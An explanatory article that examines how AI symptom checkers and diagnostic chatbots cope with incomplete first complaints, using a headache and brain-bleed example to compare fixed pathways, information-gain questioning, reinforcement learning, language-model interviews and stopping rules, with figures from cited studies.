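# How reliable are AI symptom checkers and diagnostic chatbots when a patient's first description is incomplete?

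## Why is a patient's first statement rarely enough for a diagnosis?

Symptom checkers and diagnostic chatbots are programs to which people describe a health problem to learn what might be causing it, how soon they need care, or both. All of them start from whatever the person types first, such as "my head really hurts". Most headaches are benign, and this one may well be a migraine, but a few people with the same complaint have a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed into the space around the brain, usually from a burst bulge in an artery. The message alone doesn't contain enough information to distinguish the two conditions. *Approach to the Diagnosis and Management of Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Marcolini and Hine, 2019) reports that 27 to 44% of patients with this type of haemorrhage die.

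A symptom checker, the older kind of program, takes a lay user's symptoms, usually through menus and set questions, and returns possible conditions, advice on where to seek care, or both. A diagnostic chatbot discusses symptoms in free text using a language model (software trained on enormous amounts of text to write replies). General assistants such as ChatGPT act as diagnostic chatbots whenever someone asks them about a symptom. The difference matters when the first message leaves out details, because a symptom checker asks the questions its designers wrote into it. Breda, Yousif and colleagues point out in *SymptomAI* (2026), a Google study of symptom interviews in the Fitbit app, that most consumer chatbots let the user direct the conversation.

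Plenty of people now use the chatbots. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by an American health policy organisation, found that 32% of US adults had turned to one for health information in the past year, most of them for quick advice. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest increases among first-time users and adults of 45 and older. Americans' reasons include making their own diagnoses, according to Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a Pew Research Center report, and nearly all of these users find the information helpful. Symptoms are only part of the traffic: Breda and colleagues cite an estimate that close to 20% of health conversations with AI involve assessing symptoms or discussing a condition. (That is a share of conversations and KFF's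 figure is a share of people, so multiplying the two would give nothing meaningful.)

### What the four words leave out

The opening complaint is what a patient says before anyone has asked a question. In a clinic, the doctor then takes a history by asking about the symptoms, their timing, past illness, medicines and circumstances. The doctor uses the answers to build a differential, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, usually ranked by likelihood. The doctor also has to triage, which means deciding how urgently the patient needs care and where, from self-care at home to an ambulance. A possible bleed may determine the triage decision even when several other conditions are more likely.

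Several of the obvious facts about the headache are poor guides to its cause. ICHD-3, the international classification of headache disorders, describes migraine as moderate or severe pain, typically on one side and pulsating, with nausea or a dislike of light and noise. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, also lists nausea, vomiting and sensitivity to light among the symptoms of a bleed. Severity, the only thing "really hurts" conveys, hardly helps. NICE's *Subarachnoid haemorrhage caused by a ruptured aneurysm* (2022), the evidence review behind the guideline, includes a study of 2,131 emergency patients whose headache had peaked within an hour. In that study, 99% of patients with a bleed called it the worst headache of their life, but so did about three quarters of those without one.

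A headache's timing and the patient's past experience of similar attacks are more useful for diagnosis than the complaint alone. A diagnosis of migraine under ICHD-3 requires at least five attacks, each lasting 4 to 72 hours if treatment does not cut it short, so the patient has to be asked about earlier attacks. NICE tells clinicians to establish how fast the pain came on and how long it took to peak. A "thunderclap" headache, which is sudden, severe and typically peaks within one to five minutes, is a red flag, meaning a symptom or fact that points to a dangerous condition and calls for urgent care. A stiff neck, a seizure or reduced consciousness also raises suspicion of a dangerous condition.

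A patient's description of their medical history can be true and still mislead. Marcolini and Hine describe a 50-year-old woman who had periodic migraines and treated them with over-the-counter medicines. One morning she had a headache that was "different and much more intense", and when painkillers failed she went to the emergency department. If she had typed only that she gets migraines and her head hurts, her statement would have been correct but would have left out the useful fact that this headache was unlike the others.

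A typed conversation cannot provide everything a doctor needs for a diagnosis. Symptoms are what a patient feels and can report, signs are what an examiner observes, and test results come from equipment. For example, a person can type that their neck is stiff, which is a symptom, but limited bending of the neck on examination is a sign. A chatbot can at best ask the person to try bending it and describe what happens. In the 2,131 patients, that sign was present in only 28% of bleeds but absent in 97% of the other patients, so finding it makes a bleed much more likely. The diagnosis comes from a CT scan that shows blood or, when the scan does not, sometimes from a sample of spinal fluid. A text conversation therefore cannot diagnose a bleed, but it can raise enough suspicion to send someone to an emergency department, where NICE says every suspected case should go immediately.

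### What one answer is worth

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for how far an answer should shift a suspicion. The numbers here are illustrative. Take 1,000 people with a bad headache, of whom 10 have a bleed. Suppose the pain peaks within a minute in 90% of the bleeds and in 5% of the other headaches. Ask everyone whether theirs did:

| Did the pain peak within a minute? | Bleed | No bleed | Total | Chance of a bleed |
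|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 9 | about 50 | about 59 | about 15% |
| No | 1 | about 940 | about 941 | about 0.1% |
| Before asking | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | 1% |

The same calculation as a formula, for a "yes":

P(bleed | yes) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

One short question splits a group at 1% risk into a small group at 15% and a large one at 0.1%. Most people who answer "yes" still have no bleed, because 5% of the 990 people without one is more than 90% of the 10 people with one. But a 15% risk is far too high for someone to stay at home with a painkiller. Without the question, the program can only put everyone's risk at 1%, however good its medical knowledge.

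The starting point is about right for a hospital, since Marcolini and Hine give bleeds as 1% of headaches in emergency departments. The share is presumably lower among people typing at home. The 15% has some support from *Patient with a Subarachnoid Headache*, a clinical case discussion that gives the same figure for thunderclap headaches but warns that no single feature of the history or examination can rule a bleed in or out.

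The illustration overstates how much a "no" lowers the risk of a bleed. *Subarachnoid Hemorrhage Causing a Seizure* (Rainer, Reynolds and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which only 50% of patients with a burst aneurysm had a thunderclap headache, defined as one that peaks within a minute. If the table used 50% instead of 90%, five of the roughly 945 people who answered "no" would have a bleed. That is a risk of 0.5%, five times the risk in the illustration.

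The question about onset was even less informative among the 2,131 emergency patients. Thunderclap onset occurred in 82% of the bleeds but also in 55% of the other headaches, and about 6% of the whole group had a bleed. A "yes" therefore raises the chance of a bleed to about 9%, and a "no" lowers it only to about 2.5%. Every one of these patients had a headache that peaked within an hour, so a question about speed separates them less well than it would a group that included slower headaches. Still, a system that stops after one good question relies too heavily on the answer.

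### Scoring the answer

Researchers score the list of conditions and the advice separately. They score the list by top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis is among the first k conditions. Suppose the reference diagnosis is subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, and the program lists it third, after migraine and tension headache. The case counts towards top-3 accuracy but not top-1. If the right condition is first in four of ten cases and second or third in another three, top-1 accuracy is 40% and top-3 accuracy is 70%.

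Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the case needs, such as rest at home for the person with a bleed. Over-triage means advising more urgent care than the case needs, such as an ambulance for a tension headache. The list above could score a top-3 hit even if the advice beneath it was to lie down in a dark room.

Human services under-triage too. Sonne, Egholm and colleagues (2021), in *Symptoms presented during emergency telephone calls for patients with spontaneous subarachnoid haemorrhage*, listened to the emergency calls of 224 people in Copenhagen who turned out to have a subarachnoid haemorrhage. The calls were answered by nurses or paramedics who had a decision-support system, but 48 patients (21%) did not get an ambulance with lights and sirens. The researchers think there is room for improvement, but note that sending one to every caller with symptoms like vomiting or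 being unable to stand would cause an inappropriate amount of over-triage.

### Why people leave out the important part

Those calls also show that important symptoms can go unmentioned. Of the 178 conscious patients, 53 (30%) did not report a headache, the best-known symptom of the illness. About half of those 53 had fainted, and 38% had nausea or vomiting. Some may not have had a headache, but it is usually assumed that no more than 10% of patients lack one when they reach hospital, and Sonne and colleagues suspect that some information never came up in the calls. Only one of the 224 callers mentioned sensitivity to light. The team logged the symptoms callers reported but not the absence of symptoms, so it is unclear whether the caller or the call-taker was responsible for an omission.

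Patients may omit important details because they do not know what matters for a diagnosis. Speed of onset is decisive to a neurologist but may seem an odd detail to the person in pain. Patients' wording can also be ambiguous. "It came out of nowhere" could mean that the pain peaked in seconds, or only that nothing obvious set it off. Illness itself can also make symptoms harder to describe. NICE advises clinicians to ask witnesses about the onset when a person with a possible bleed struggles to describe it because of a language problem, a learning disability or altered consciousness. A chatbot has no witness to ask when the patient is alone.

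In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) studied how people write to chatbots about their health. They filtered two large public collections of chatbot logs down to about 11,000 health conversations containing 25,000 user messages. The average message was 24 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), or a sentence or two. In 55% of the conversations, the user wrote once, got a reply and stopped, so they never supplied any details missing from that first message.

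In one message that a research team uses to explain its coding scheme, the writer lists dizziness, a runny nose, "I can't breathe", boredom and no appetite, and asks what is wrong. The writer gives all five the same weight, but "I can't breathe" might mean a blocked nose or an emergency, and only a further question would show which.

Paruchuri and colleagues also looked for conversations in which users asked for a diagnosis or treatment before giving the relevant history. In one, a user asked how to lower a laboratory value. The user mentioned only after the first answer that a clinician had called the value genetic and not something to act on, so that answer had addressed a problem the user did not have.

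The study gives examples of this pattern but no count, so it doesn't show how common incomplete messages are. The 55% figure doesn't measure this either, because many health conversations are general questions ("What is a vasectomy?") that need no history. The logs are also only in English, some are years old, and people who know their words will enter a public dataset may hold back. Evidence about consequences has to come from experiments, such as the Oxford trial with lay users. Breda and colleagues attribute that trial's poor results largely to incomplete or misrepresented information.

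### How much can a history settle?

If a patient could supply the missing facts, good questions might recover most of them. Writers on medical AI often support this hope with a statistic. Breda and colleagues, for instance, state that history-taking alone provides the basis for 75–80% of diagnoses, citing three studies from 1975, 1992 and 2000. All three studies are small, and none involved a computer.

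The oldest study cited here is *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis* (Hampton, Harrison and colleagues, 1975). Doctors at a British outpatient clinic wrote down their diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history, and again after examining the patient. They could name up to three possibilities each time. Two months later, the researchers compared these diagnoses with the one finally accepted. In 66 of 80 patients (83%), the final diagnosis matched the one the doctor had reached before the examination.

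In a 1992 study of 80 outpatients with new or previously undiagnosed conditions, Peterson and colleagues attributed the final diagnosis to the patient's history in 61 cases (76%). Roshan and Rao, in *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* (2000), did so in 77 of 98 cases (79%), after excluding two patients left without a diagnosis.

The figure is real, but it doesn't reflect the history alone. In the 1975 study, a general practitioner had already seen each patient and written a letter, and in 37 of the 80 cases the final diagnosis was the general practitioner's original one. *A is for aphorism*, an Australian article on medical sayings, suggests that the lesson might equally have been "half the diagnosis is in the referral letter", and adds that the illnesses had had more time to become apparent by the clinic visit. Hampton and colleagues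 excluded 40 patients referred for high blood pressure, described the remaining complaints as relatively non-urgent, and warned against extrapolating to other situations. They wrote that physical signs may be of paramount importance in emergencies. Their doctors were also worse at predicting what care a patient would need, which is closer to triage, than at diagnosing. After the history, they predicted it correctly in 60 of the 80 cases.

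The share of diagnoses that are correct after the history also varies with the complaint. *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients* describes a study by Leuppi and colleagues of 243 patients with chest symptoms, in which the diagnosis made after the history was correct in only 41% of cases. Chest pain and breathlessness are also symptoms that worried people are likely to look up on their phones.

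The larger problem in applying these studies to text chat is that the histories came from trained doctors who questioned patients face to face and could follow up vague answers. The results suggest that asking questions is worthwhile, but they do not show that a chatbot will ask the right ones or that typed replies convey as much as a conversation in a consulting room. Nor do they support diagnosing from an opening complaint.

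*The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter*, a study of how doctors form and discard diagnostic ideas, found that their early hypotheses were often accurate despite resting on very limited information. The physical examination and urgent laboratory tests added few correct hypotheses and did more to eliminate wrong ones. Similarly, a first guess of migraine for "my head really hurts" would often be right, and further questions mainly help the patients for whom it is wrong.

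## How do these systems choose the next question?

A program given only "my head really hurts" could ask about hundreds of things, but users will answer only so many questions. Some designers write out the order of questions in advance, some compute it from probabilities, and some have a program learn it through practice. Most diagnostic chatbots leave the choice to the language model. The methods also differ in what the program stores after each answer, and this difference largely explains which patients each method serves badly.

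### Fixed pathways that begin with the dangers

England's National Health Service runs a symptom checker, NHS 111 online, and a telephone line for urgent problems. Both use the same algorithm, according to the NHS website. The online user picks one of about 120 topics and answers questions about it. The checker then recommends anything from self-care to a visit to an emergency department, but it does not give a diagnosis.

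The algorithm, NHS Pathways, is a large set of linked question sequences. NHS Digital's *How it works* describes their order for the telephone service. A call handler without clinical training first asks about consciousness, breathing, choking and fits. The handler also checks for a few conditions, such as heart attack and stroke, that callers often suggest themselves and are often right about. If an answer is serious enough, an ambulance is sent and the questions end. Otherwise, the handler finds the main symptom on a picture of the body, and each answer determines the next question until the pathway reaches a recommendation. Less urgent possibilities come later, so longer calls generally involve milder problems.

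The program needs very little information to choose the next question. NHS Digital's *Patient Triage API*, a draft specification for software that connects to NHS Pathways, lists what determines the next step: the patient's age and gender, whether the patient or someone else is answering, the skills of the person asking, any national or regional policy (during an epidemic, for example) and all the answers so far. The list includes no probabilities, and the answers so far mark a position in the pathway.

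One advantage is that a doctor can read a pathway and object to a particular step. Senior clinicians from the medical royal colleges scrutinise the content, according to the Royal College of General Practitioners' page *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*. Another advantage is that the questions are ordered by how dangerous a condition is, not how likely it is. A designer following this principle would put the question about sudden onset near the top of a headache pathway, even though most people will answer "no". This ordering may lead to over-triage. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* (Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 27 studies and found that triage by algorithm tended to be more risk averse than triage by health professionals.

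Fixed pathways work poorly for patients with several symptoms. NHS 111 online handles one symptom at a time and tells people to pick the one that bothers them most. The chatbot user who listed dizziness, a runny nose and "I can't breathe" might pick the runny nose. Telephone handlers ask about breathing at the start, so they could still catch the breathing problem, and they should ask a clinician if they cannot identify a main symptom.

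A symptom without a topic has no pathway, and the system cannot use a remark such as "different and much more intense" unless someone wrote an answer option for it. The online service also cannot advise on conditions people already know they have, which is a problem for someone with migraines who can't tell whether a new headache is another migraine.

An answer of "I don't know" causes less trouble than a mistaken "no". The specification's sample question offers "yes", "not sure" and "no" as separate answers, so the pathway's author can send an unsure person down the more cautious branch. After a mistaken "no", the pathway moves on to milder possibilities and may never return to the more serious ones.

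### Asking whatever reduces uncertainty most

A probabilistic symptom checker stores a probability for each disease and a table of how often each finding occurs in each disease. After each answer, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities, which still sum to 1. To choose the next question, it calculates how each possible answer would change the probabilities, then asks the question that should leave the least uncertainty.

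The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in units called bits:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum runs over all the diseases, and p is the probability of each. Entropy is zero when one diagnosis is certain and highest when all are equally likely. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care* gives the example of a general practitioner with four equally likely diagnoses, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Learning that the patient has chest pain on exertion shifts the probabilities to 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Entropy falls to 1.36 bits, so the finding provides 0.64 bits of information.

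A program has to choose its question before it hears the answer, so it averages over the possible answers according to how likely they are. For a yes-or-no question, the expected information gain is:

Gain = H(now) − [P(yes) × H(after yes) + P(no) × H(after no)]

In the earlier headache example, 1% of people have a bleed, and the pain peaks within a minute in 90% of bleeds and 5% of other headaches. The starting entropy is 0.0808 bits. About 5.9% of people will answer "yes", which leaves 0.619 bits of uncertainty, because a 15% risk is far from settled. The other 94.1% will answer "no", which leaves 0.012 bits. The weighted average is 0.0476 bits, so the question gains about 0.033. For comparison, suppose that light bothers 60% of people with a bleed and 50% of the rest:

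| Question | Share answering "yes" | Chance of a bleed after "yes" | Chance of a bleed after "no" | Expected entropy afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the pain peak within a minute? | 5.9% | 15.4% | 0.1% | 0.0476 bits | 0.033 bits |
| Does light bother you? | 50.1% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0805 bits | 0.0003 bits |

The question about onset removes over 100 times as much uncertainty, about 41% of the starting amount. That is a lot for a single question. *Entropy removal of clinical features* applied the same measure to symptoms, examination findings and tests across many diseases, and found that nearly half of these features removed less than 20%.

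Some symptom checkers use a simpler rule. The program in *A light-weight symptom checker and its methodological validation* asks about whichever symptom currently has the highest confidence value, even if another would be more informative. *"My nose is running." "Are you also coughing?"* (2022) explains that this is a drawback because a symptom can be very common in the suspected disease and still be useless for distinguishing that disease from others, as fever often is.

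Tests of information gain in conversation have had mixed results. *MedKGI* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) had a small language model diagnose simulated patients based on medical exam questions. The program chose which symptoms to ask about by information gain, using a graph of diseases and findings. It got 69.8% of the diagnoses right, against 31.1% when it picked symptoms from the graph at random. But the same language model got 59.4% right when it asked its own questions. The fairer estimate of the benefit is therefore about ten percentage points, which includes the help from the graph and from a structured record of the answers.

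The program's probabilities were also crude. It treated all the symptoms linked to a disease as equally likely, and it based its starting probabilities on how similar in meaning the names of symptoms and diseases were, rather than on how common the diseases are.

Saley, Gurnani and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result in *ProbMedTOD*. Their system calculates disease probabilities and shows them to a language model, which then chooses the question. A version that always asked the question with the highest immediate gain did worse than this system in six of eight comparisons and tied in one. With one 8-billion-parameter model and 197 hospital cases of lung disease, that version's top-1 accuracy was 31%, compared with 38% for the language model alone and 49% for the full system.

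Saley and colleagues put this down to short-sightedness, since the question that reveals the most now may not lead to the best series of questions. For instance, asking whether a patient has had migraines before may reveal little about a bleed. But if the patient says yes, the system can then ask whether this headache is like the others, and that answer can reveal a lot.

### What the probabilities handle badly

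The estimates also depend on how a system handles "I don't know". The light-weight symptom checker leaves its disease scores unchanged when the user is unsure, which is sensible if unsure answers are equally common in all the diseases. They may not be, since someone who fainted can't say how fast the pain peaked, and fainting is itself a warning sign. Recording "I don't know" as "no" is worse. In the headache example, that would cut the estimated risk of a bleed from 1% to 0.1% without any evidence. The standard simulated patient in Saley and colleagues' tests similarly answers "no" whenever the patient's notes don't mention a symptom.

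Most of these programs also assume that, within any one disease, symptoms occur independently. Suppose a program asks whether the headache came on suddenly and then whether it peaked within a minute. These are nearly the same question, but the program would count two "yes" answers as separate evidence. A "yes" is 18 times as likely with a bleed (90% against 5%), so counting it twice would put the risk at 77% instead of 15%. Errors like this can make a program's estimates overconfident. Saley and colleagues found that their network's raw probabilities were overconfident, although a simple correction fitted on other cases helped a good deal.

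Another common assumption is that the patient has exactly one disease. ProbMedTOD calculates probabilities this way, so evidence for pneumonia automatically counts against heart failure, even in a patient who has both. If the patient's disease isn't on the program's list, the probabilities still add up to 1, all of it divided among the wrong diseases.

### Why a deadly possibility can wait its turn

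Information gain looked good in the headache example partly because the only thing to find out was whether there was a bleed. A real program also has to tell the common headaches apart. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 people have a bleed, 495 have migraine and 495 have a tension headache. The program can ask whether the pain throbs, which it does in 80% of the migraines, 20% of the tension headaches and 50% of the bleeds. (These numbers are again illustrative.)

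Asking about throbbing gains about 0.28 bits of information, roughly eight times the 0.033 bits gained by asking about onset, so the program asks about throbbing first. The answer helps to separate two conditions that are rarely dangerous, but the chance of a bleed, the dangerous condition, stays at 1% whether the patient says yes or no.

Even an infallible question about bleeds would not change the order. At a risk of 1%, the total uncertainty, or entropy, about whether someone has a bleed is only 0.081 bits, so the question could not gain more than that. Entropy is low here because the program already puts the chance of no bleed at 99%, and the formula doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do.

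The program may still ask about onset later, but there is a risk that it first assigns migraine a high enough probability to stop asking questions. A designer can prevent this by giving more weight to dangerous errors, or by following the order of NHS Pathways and asking a few red-flag questions before the formula chooses the rest.

### Learning to ask by trial and error

Reinforcement learning replaces the formula with practice. A program conducts a great many simulated consultations, gets a score for each and gradually shifts towards the choices that led to better scores. The set-up has three parts:

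- The state is what the program knows so far: typically the patient's age and sex, and a list of findings marked as present, absent or not yet asked about.
- The actions are to ask about one of the findings, or to stop and name a disease.
- The reward is positive for a correct diagnosis and negative for a wrong one, usually with a small deduction for each question.

After each answer, the program updates the list and picks the action with the highest expected total reward, based on its training. Because the main reward comes at the end, a question can be valued for making a later one useful. The program should therefore be less likely to overlook such questions than one that chooses by immediate gain.

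The scoring can still train a program to skip important questions. Suppose a correct diagnosis adds 1 point, a wrong one subtracts 1 and each question subtracts 0.05. Asking a question then raises the expected score only if it raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by more than 2.5 percentage points. In the original two-way headache example, the best guess before any question is "no bleed", which is right 99% of the time. If the pain peaked within a minute, the risk of a bleed rises to 15%, but "no bleed" is still the best guess. On its own, the question about onset never changes the diagnosis, so asking it only loses 0.05 points. A program trained this way would learn to skip it, although patients with a 15% risk clearly need to go to a hospital.

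Training also requires huge numbers of patients who can answer any question the program might ask, and real data rarely provide them. *DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) notes that public medical records often lack information on symptoms. Datasets based on real conversations are small, and they don't show whether a patient had a symptom that nobody mentioned. The researchers therefore created about 1.3 million synthetic patients, covering 49 diseases, 110 symptoms and 113 items of medical history and risk factors.

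For each simulated patient in the DDXPlus dataset, an age, a sex and a region were drawn first, then a disease, and then symptoms and history according to how often each occurs with that disease in people of that age and sex. The rates came from a knowledge base compiled from over 20,000 medical papers. A telemedicine company's rule-based program then used all of the patient's facts to produce a differential diagnosis. Unlike earlier datasets with only yes-or-no symptoms, DDXPlus includes questions with several possible answers, so a program can ask where the pain is instead of asking about the arm, the ankle and so on one at a time.

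The dataset is simpler than real life. All 49 diseases are linked to cough, sore throat or breathing problems, and for a given disease, the symptoms are mostly independent of each other. Fansi Tchango and colleagues also raised the rates of very rare diseases to 10% and capped those of the most common at 100%, because three conditions would otherwise have made up more than half of the patients. A program trained on these data would greatly overestimate how common very rare diseases are.

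They also discarded every patient whose disease was missing from the rule-based program's differential. The disease was sometimes missing because the patient had too few symptoms, and good questions matter most for those patients.

Each simulated patient has a single target disease and a definite set of facts, so a program that practises on them gets no experience with "sort of", "I don't know" or an answer that contradicts an earlier one unless the designers add such answers. The program can also ask only about symptoms included in its set of actions. The same dataset supplies many of the test cases for newer systems, including ProbMedTOD, so good results on it may partly reflect how orderly the patients are.

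### Letting the language model write the question

A plain chatbot stores only the conversation. Each time the user replies, the model receives the whole exchange along with the developer's instructions and writes the next message. It has no separate table of diseases and probabilities and no formula for comparing possible questions.

A language model is the most flexible of these methods. The user can mention any symptom in any words. If someone writes that the pain "came out of nowhere", the model can ask whether they mean that it peaked within seconds, and it can rephrase the question if they don't know. It can also detect that two answers conflict, but it isn't guaranteed to.

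Developers can let the model choose its own questions or have it work through a standard history, which covers where the pain is, what it feels like, when it started, how long it lasts, what makes it better or worse, past illness, medicines and family history. A checklist makes the model less likely to leave out a question such as when a headache started. However, it also uses up questions on items that hardly matter for a particular patient, and the model can mark an item as covered after a vague answer. Trials with real users are needed to show which approach works better.

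*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models question patients who may have more than one illness. Six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, interviewed simulated patients with one to four conditions and could ask up to 20 questions. No model named the exact set of conditions in more than 10% of the interviews.

That score is strict, since one missing or extra condition counts as a failure. Even with the whole record supplied, the best result was only 26%, so poor questions are only part of the problem. But the interviews hardly got longer as the number of conditions rose, and in controlled experiments the questions stayed close to the diagnosis that the opening findings suggested. The models found a second illness mainly when an already known finding pointed to it.

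Kesmen and colleagues also compared GPT-5.6 with a decision tree on synthetic patients with respiratory illnesses. At each step, the tree chose from a menu the question that would most reduce uncertainty about the whole set of conditions. GPT-5.6 chose from the same menu but asked more questions and gained less information, so even a strong model can ask inefficient questions. Using synthetic patients favours the tree, though, because the tree relies on knowing how often findings and conditions occur together, which is much easier to know for them than for real patients.

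### Tying the model to a graph

Hybrid systems try to keep the language model's flexibility while giving it a better way to choose the next question. Saley and colleagues describe a patient who has had a cough for three weeks and has started coughing up blood. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, next asked about a headache. Their hybrid system gave tuberculosis an 89% probability and asked about fever or chills.

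Systems differ in how much of the choice they leave to the language model. In *Ask Patients with Patience* (2025), the program uses expected entropy to pick from a pool of candidate questions. In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026), a controller picks the topic from a graph of medical relations, so the choice is the same whichever language model is used. Other systems give the model the graph as text and let it choose.

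Won, Kook and Jo took that approach in *Think Like a Doctor* (2026). They turned a Korean textbook for a medical licensing examination into a graph of 338 diseases linked to symptoms, causes and risk factors. After each reply, a trained model scores all the diseases and selects the few most likely (selecting two worked best). The program then collects the findings linked to those diseases, other diseases that share those findings, and the other diseases' findings. A second model receives this part of the graph as plain sentences, together with the conversation, and either asks a question or gives a diagnosis.

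The test used 275 simulated patients based on emergency department records. Won and colleagues made them vague about where a symptom was, what it felt like, when it began, how long it lasted and what affected it. With GPT-4.1-mini asking the questions, top-1 accuracy rose from 14.2% without the graph to 24.3% with the full system. This is the share of recorded diagnoses ranked first, rather than the share of patients, because 23 patients had two diagnoses. The conversations also grew from 7.5 turns to 14.1, so some of the gain may come from asking more questions. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on synthetic consultations reached 25.0% in 6.9 turns.

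These scores are low partly because the right disease often never reached the second model. In the best configuration, the selected part of the graph contained it only 56% of the time at the end of the conversation. About a quarter of the diagnosable records involved diseases outside the graph. The main test left these records out, and when the researchers tested some of them separately, the system found none of the diseases.

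Adding an "other" category let the system flag 90% of those cases in its top four answers, but top-1 accuracy for the diseases in the graph fell by half, to 12.2%. Four doctors who played patients in 20 sessions found the questions generally natural, but said the system sometimes asked too little about red flags and past illness.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) built *DocCHA*, a hybrid that scores how complete the patient's description is. The symptom score combines how many of a likely disease's typical symptoms have come up with how many details, such as onset and severity, the patient has given for each. If the score is too low, the program asks another question, giving priority to symptoms whose frequency differs most between the candidate diagnoses. It then scores the patient's history in a similar way. In the last stage, the language model draws a graph linking the findings to a diagnosis,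 and the program asks about the weakest link.

Liu and colleagues tested DocCHA on 100 children's consultations and 120 other cases, all translated from Chinese. The simulated patient answered from the real transcript or replied that they hadn't noticed. In the children's cases, accuracy rose from 90.7% with GPT-4o alone to 95.9% with DocCHA. In the other cases, it rose from 90.0% to 94.1%. Liu and colleagues also claim in the paper's summary that symptom recall improved by over 30%, but their results table doesn't support that. The share of relevant facts obtained in the children's cases rose only from 52.1% to 54.5%.

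The high accuracy with barely half of the facts suggests that many cases were easy to guess. The children's dataset covers only ten common diagnoses. On harder cases, DocCHA's symptom score could mislead, because the model is instructed to guess the most likely diagnosis and then ask about its typical symptoms. If a patient says "my head really hurts", the model might ask about nausea and light sensitivity, which fit migraine but do little to reveal a brain bleed.

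It is also unclear how much a graph adds to a strong model. Saley and colleagues' network raised one small model's top-1 accuracy from 37% to 48% on DDXPlus patients. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy fell from 70% to 67% on the same patients and rose from 63% to 64% on the lung cases. Whenever the network's final list left out the right disease, results got worse for both weak and strong models. The gains that Won and Liu and their colleagues report come from older or smaller models, so they may shrink or disappear with better ones.

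Unclear answers lowered Gemini's accuracy on DDXPlus more than the network did. When the simulated patients sometimes guessed or said they weren't sure, accuracy without the network fell from 70% to 62%, and adding the network lowered it to 59%.

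## When should a system stop asking and give an answer?

Any system that asks questions needs a rule for when to stop and give an answer, called a stopping rule. Another question might change the advice, but it also takes time, and people who are in pain or losing patience may close the app before they get any advice.

*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to train language models to stop at the right point, gives a formula for the trade-off between asking another question and answering now. In simplified form, an answer given after t questions earns a reward of γ^t × r, where r scores the answer (say, 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one) and γ is slightly below 1, so each question reduces the reward a little. Suppose γ = 0.98 and a system would be right 70% of the time if it answered now. Another question is worth asking only if it would raise that figure above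 71.4% (70% divided by 0.98).

The hard part is estimating how much a patient's answer will help before asking the question. More information doesn't always help, because it can lead a language model to focus on irrelevant details.

### Rules in use

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of questions. This makes the length of the conversation predictable but doesn't adjust to the patient, so some people answer unnecessary questions and others are cut off too early. Designers therefore often combine a maximum number of questions with another stopping rule. In *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the model may end the interview whenever it judges the evidence sufficient, but it must give a diagnosis after ten turns.

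A system can also stop when its leading diagnosis passes a probability threshold. The baseline version of *MeDxAgent* (2026), which divides a consultation among several programs, stops at a stated confidence of 95% or after 20 turns. A 95% threshold can be far too lax for a rare and dangerous condition. In the headache example, "not a bleed" is 99% certain before the first question, so it already passes. A system that is 95% sure of migraine could still leave a 5% chance of a bleed.

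Required questions avoid this problem if they cover the dangerous conditions, but everyone has to answer them. NHS Pathways, which asks about emergencies first, works roughly this way.

Many chatbots stop asking questions when the language model judges that it has enough information. Developers can also limit the number of questions. Saley and colleagues let their model stop when it judges that more facts would not change the ranking of diagnoses, but it must ask at least five questions and can ask no more than 60.

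Tabassum and Kaiser (2025), in *Towards Explainable Conversational AI for Early Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, describe a GPT-4o chatbot that asks about symptoms until the user has confirmed at least eight or it has asked 20 questions. It then asks for laboratory results relevant to the three leading conditions and gives its assessment. The chatbot explains why it is asking each question and shows how the answers change the ranking. On one sample screen, after the user answers "no" to chest pain, the confidence in tuberculosis falls to 19% and the confidence in viral fever rises to 27%.

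Eight confirmed symptoms is an odd threshold for deciding that the system has enough information. Its knowledge base lists only six to ten symptoms per condition, so a patient would need to confirm nearly all of them, and many conversations will presumably reach the 20-question limit. The threshold also ignores symptoms the patient denies, although a clear "no" can be very informative. Symptoms common to viral fever and COVID-19 count towards the eight even though they don't help distinguish the two.

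The chatbot calculates its confidence in each condition with this formula, limited to between 0 and 0.95:

confidence = 0.9 × [1 − e^(−0.15S) + min(ln(1 + n)/4, 0.5) − min(0.15N, 0.6)]

S is the condition's accumulated score, n is the number of matching symptoms and N is the penalty for denied ones. Tabassum and Kaiser chose curves that flatten out, so that each extra symptom in a long list of vague ones adds less. But the formula doesn't include how common the condition is, so eight exact matches with a weight of 1 and no denials give the maximum of 95% for both a common illness and a very rare one.

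In tests, the chatbot ranked the right condition first in 90% of cases and in the top three in all of them. But it covers only 14 conditions, and migraine is the only headache disorder among them, so it could not identify a brain bleed no matter how many questions it asked.

### How small a risk justifies a referral?

A system can decide to send someone to hospital without having a diagnosis. It only has to judge whether the probability of a dangerous condition, p, is high enough to justify the visit. That depends on how bad an unneeded visit would be, C_u, and how bad a missed case would be, C_m.

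Referring the person has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_u, because the visit is unneeded if they don't have the condition. Sending them home has an expected cost of p × C_m. Referral is therefore the better choice when:

p × C_m > (1 − p) × C_u

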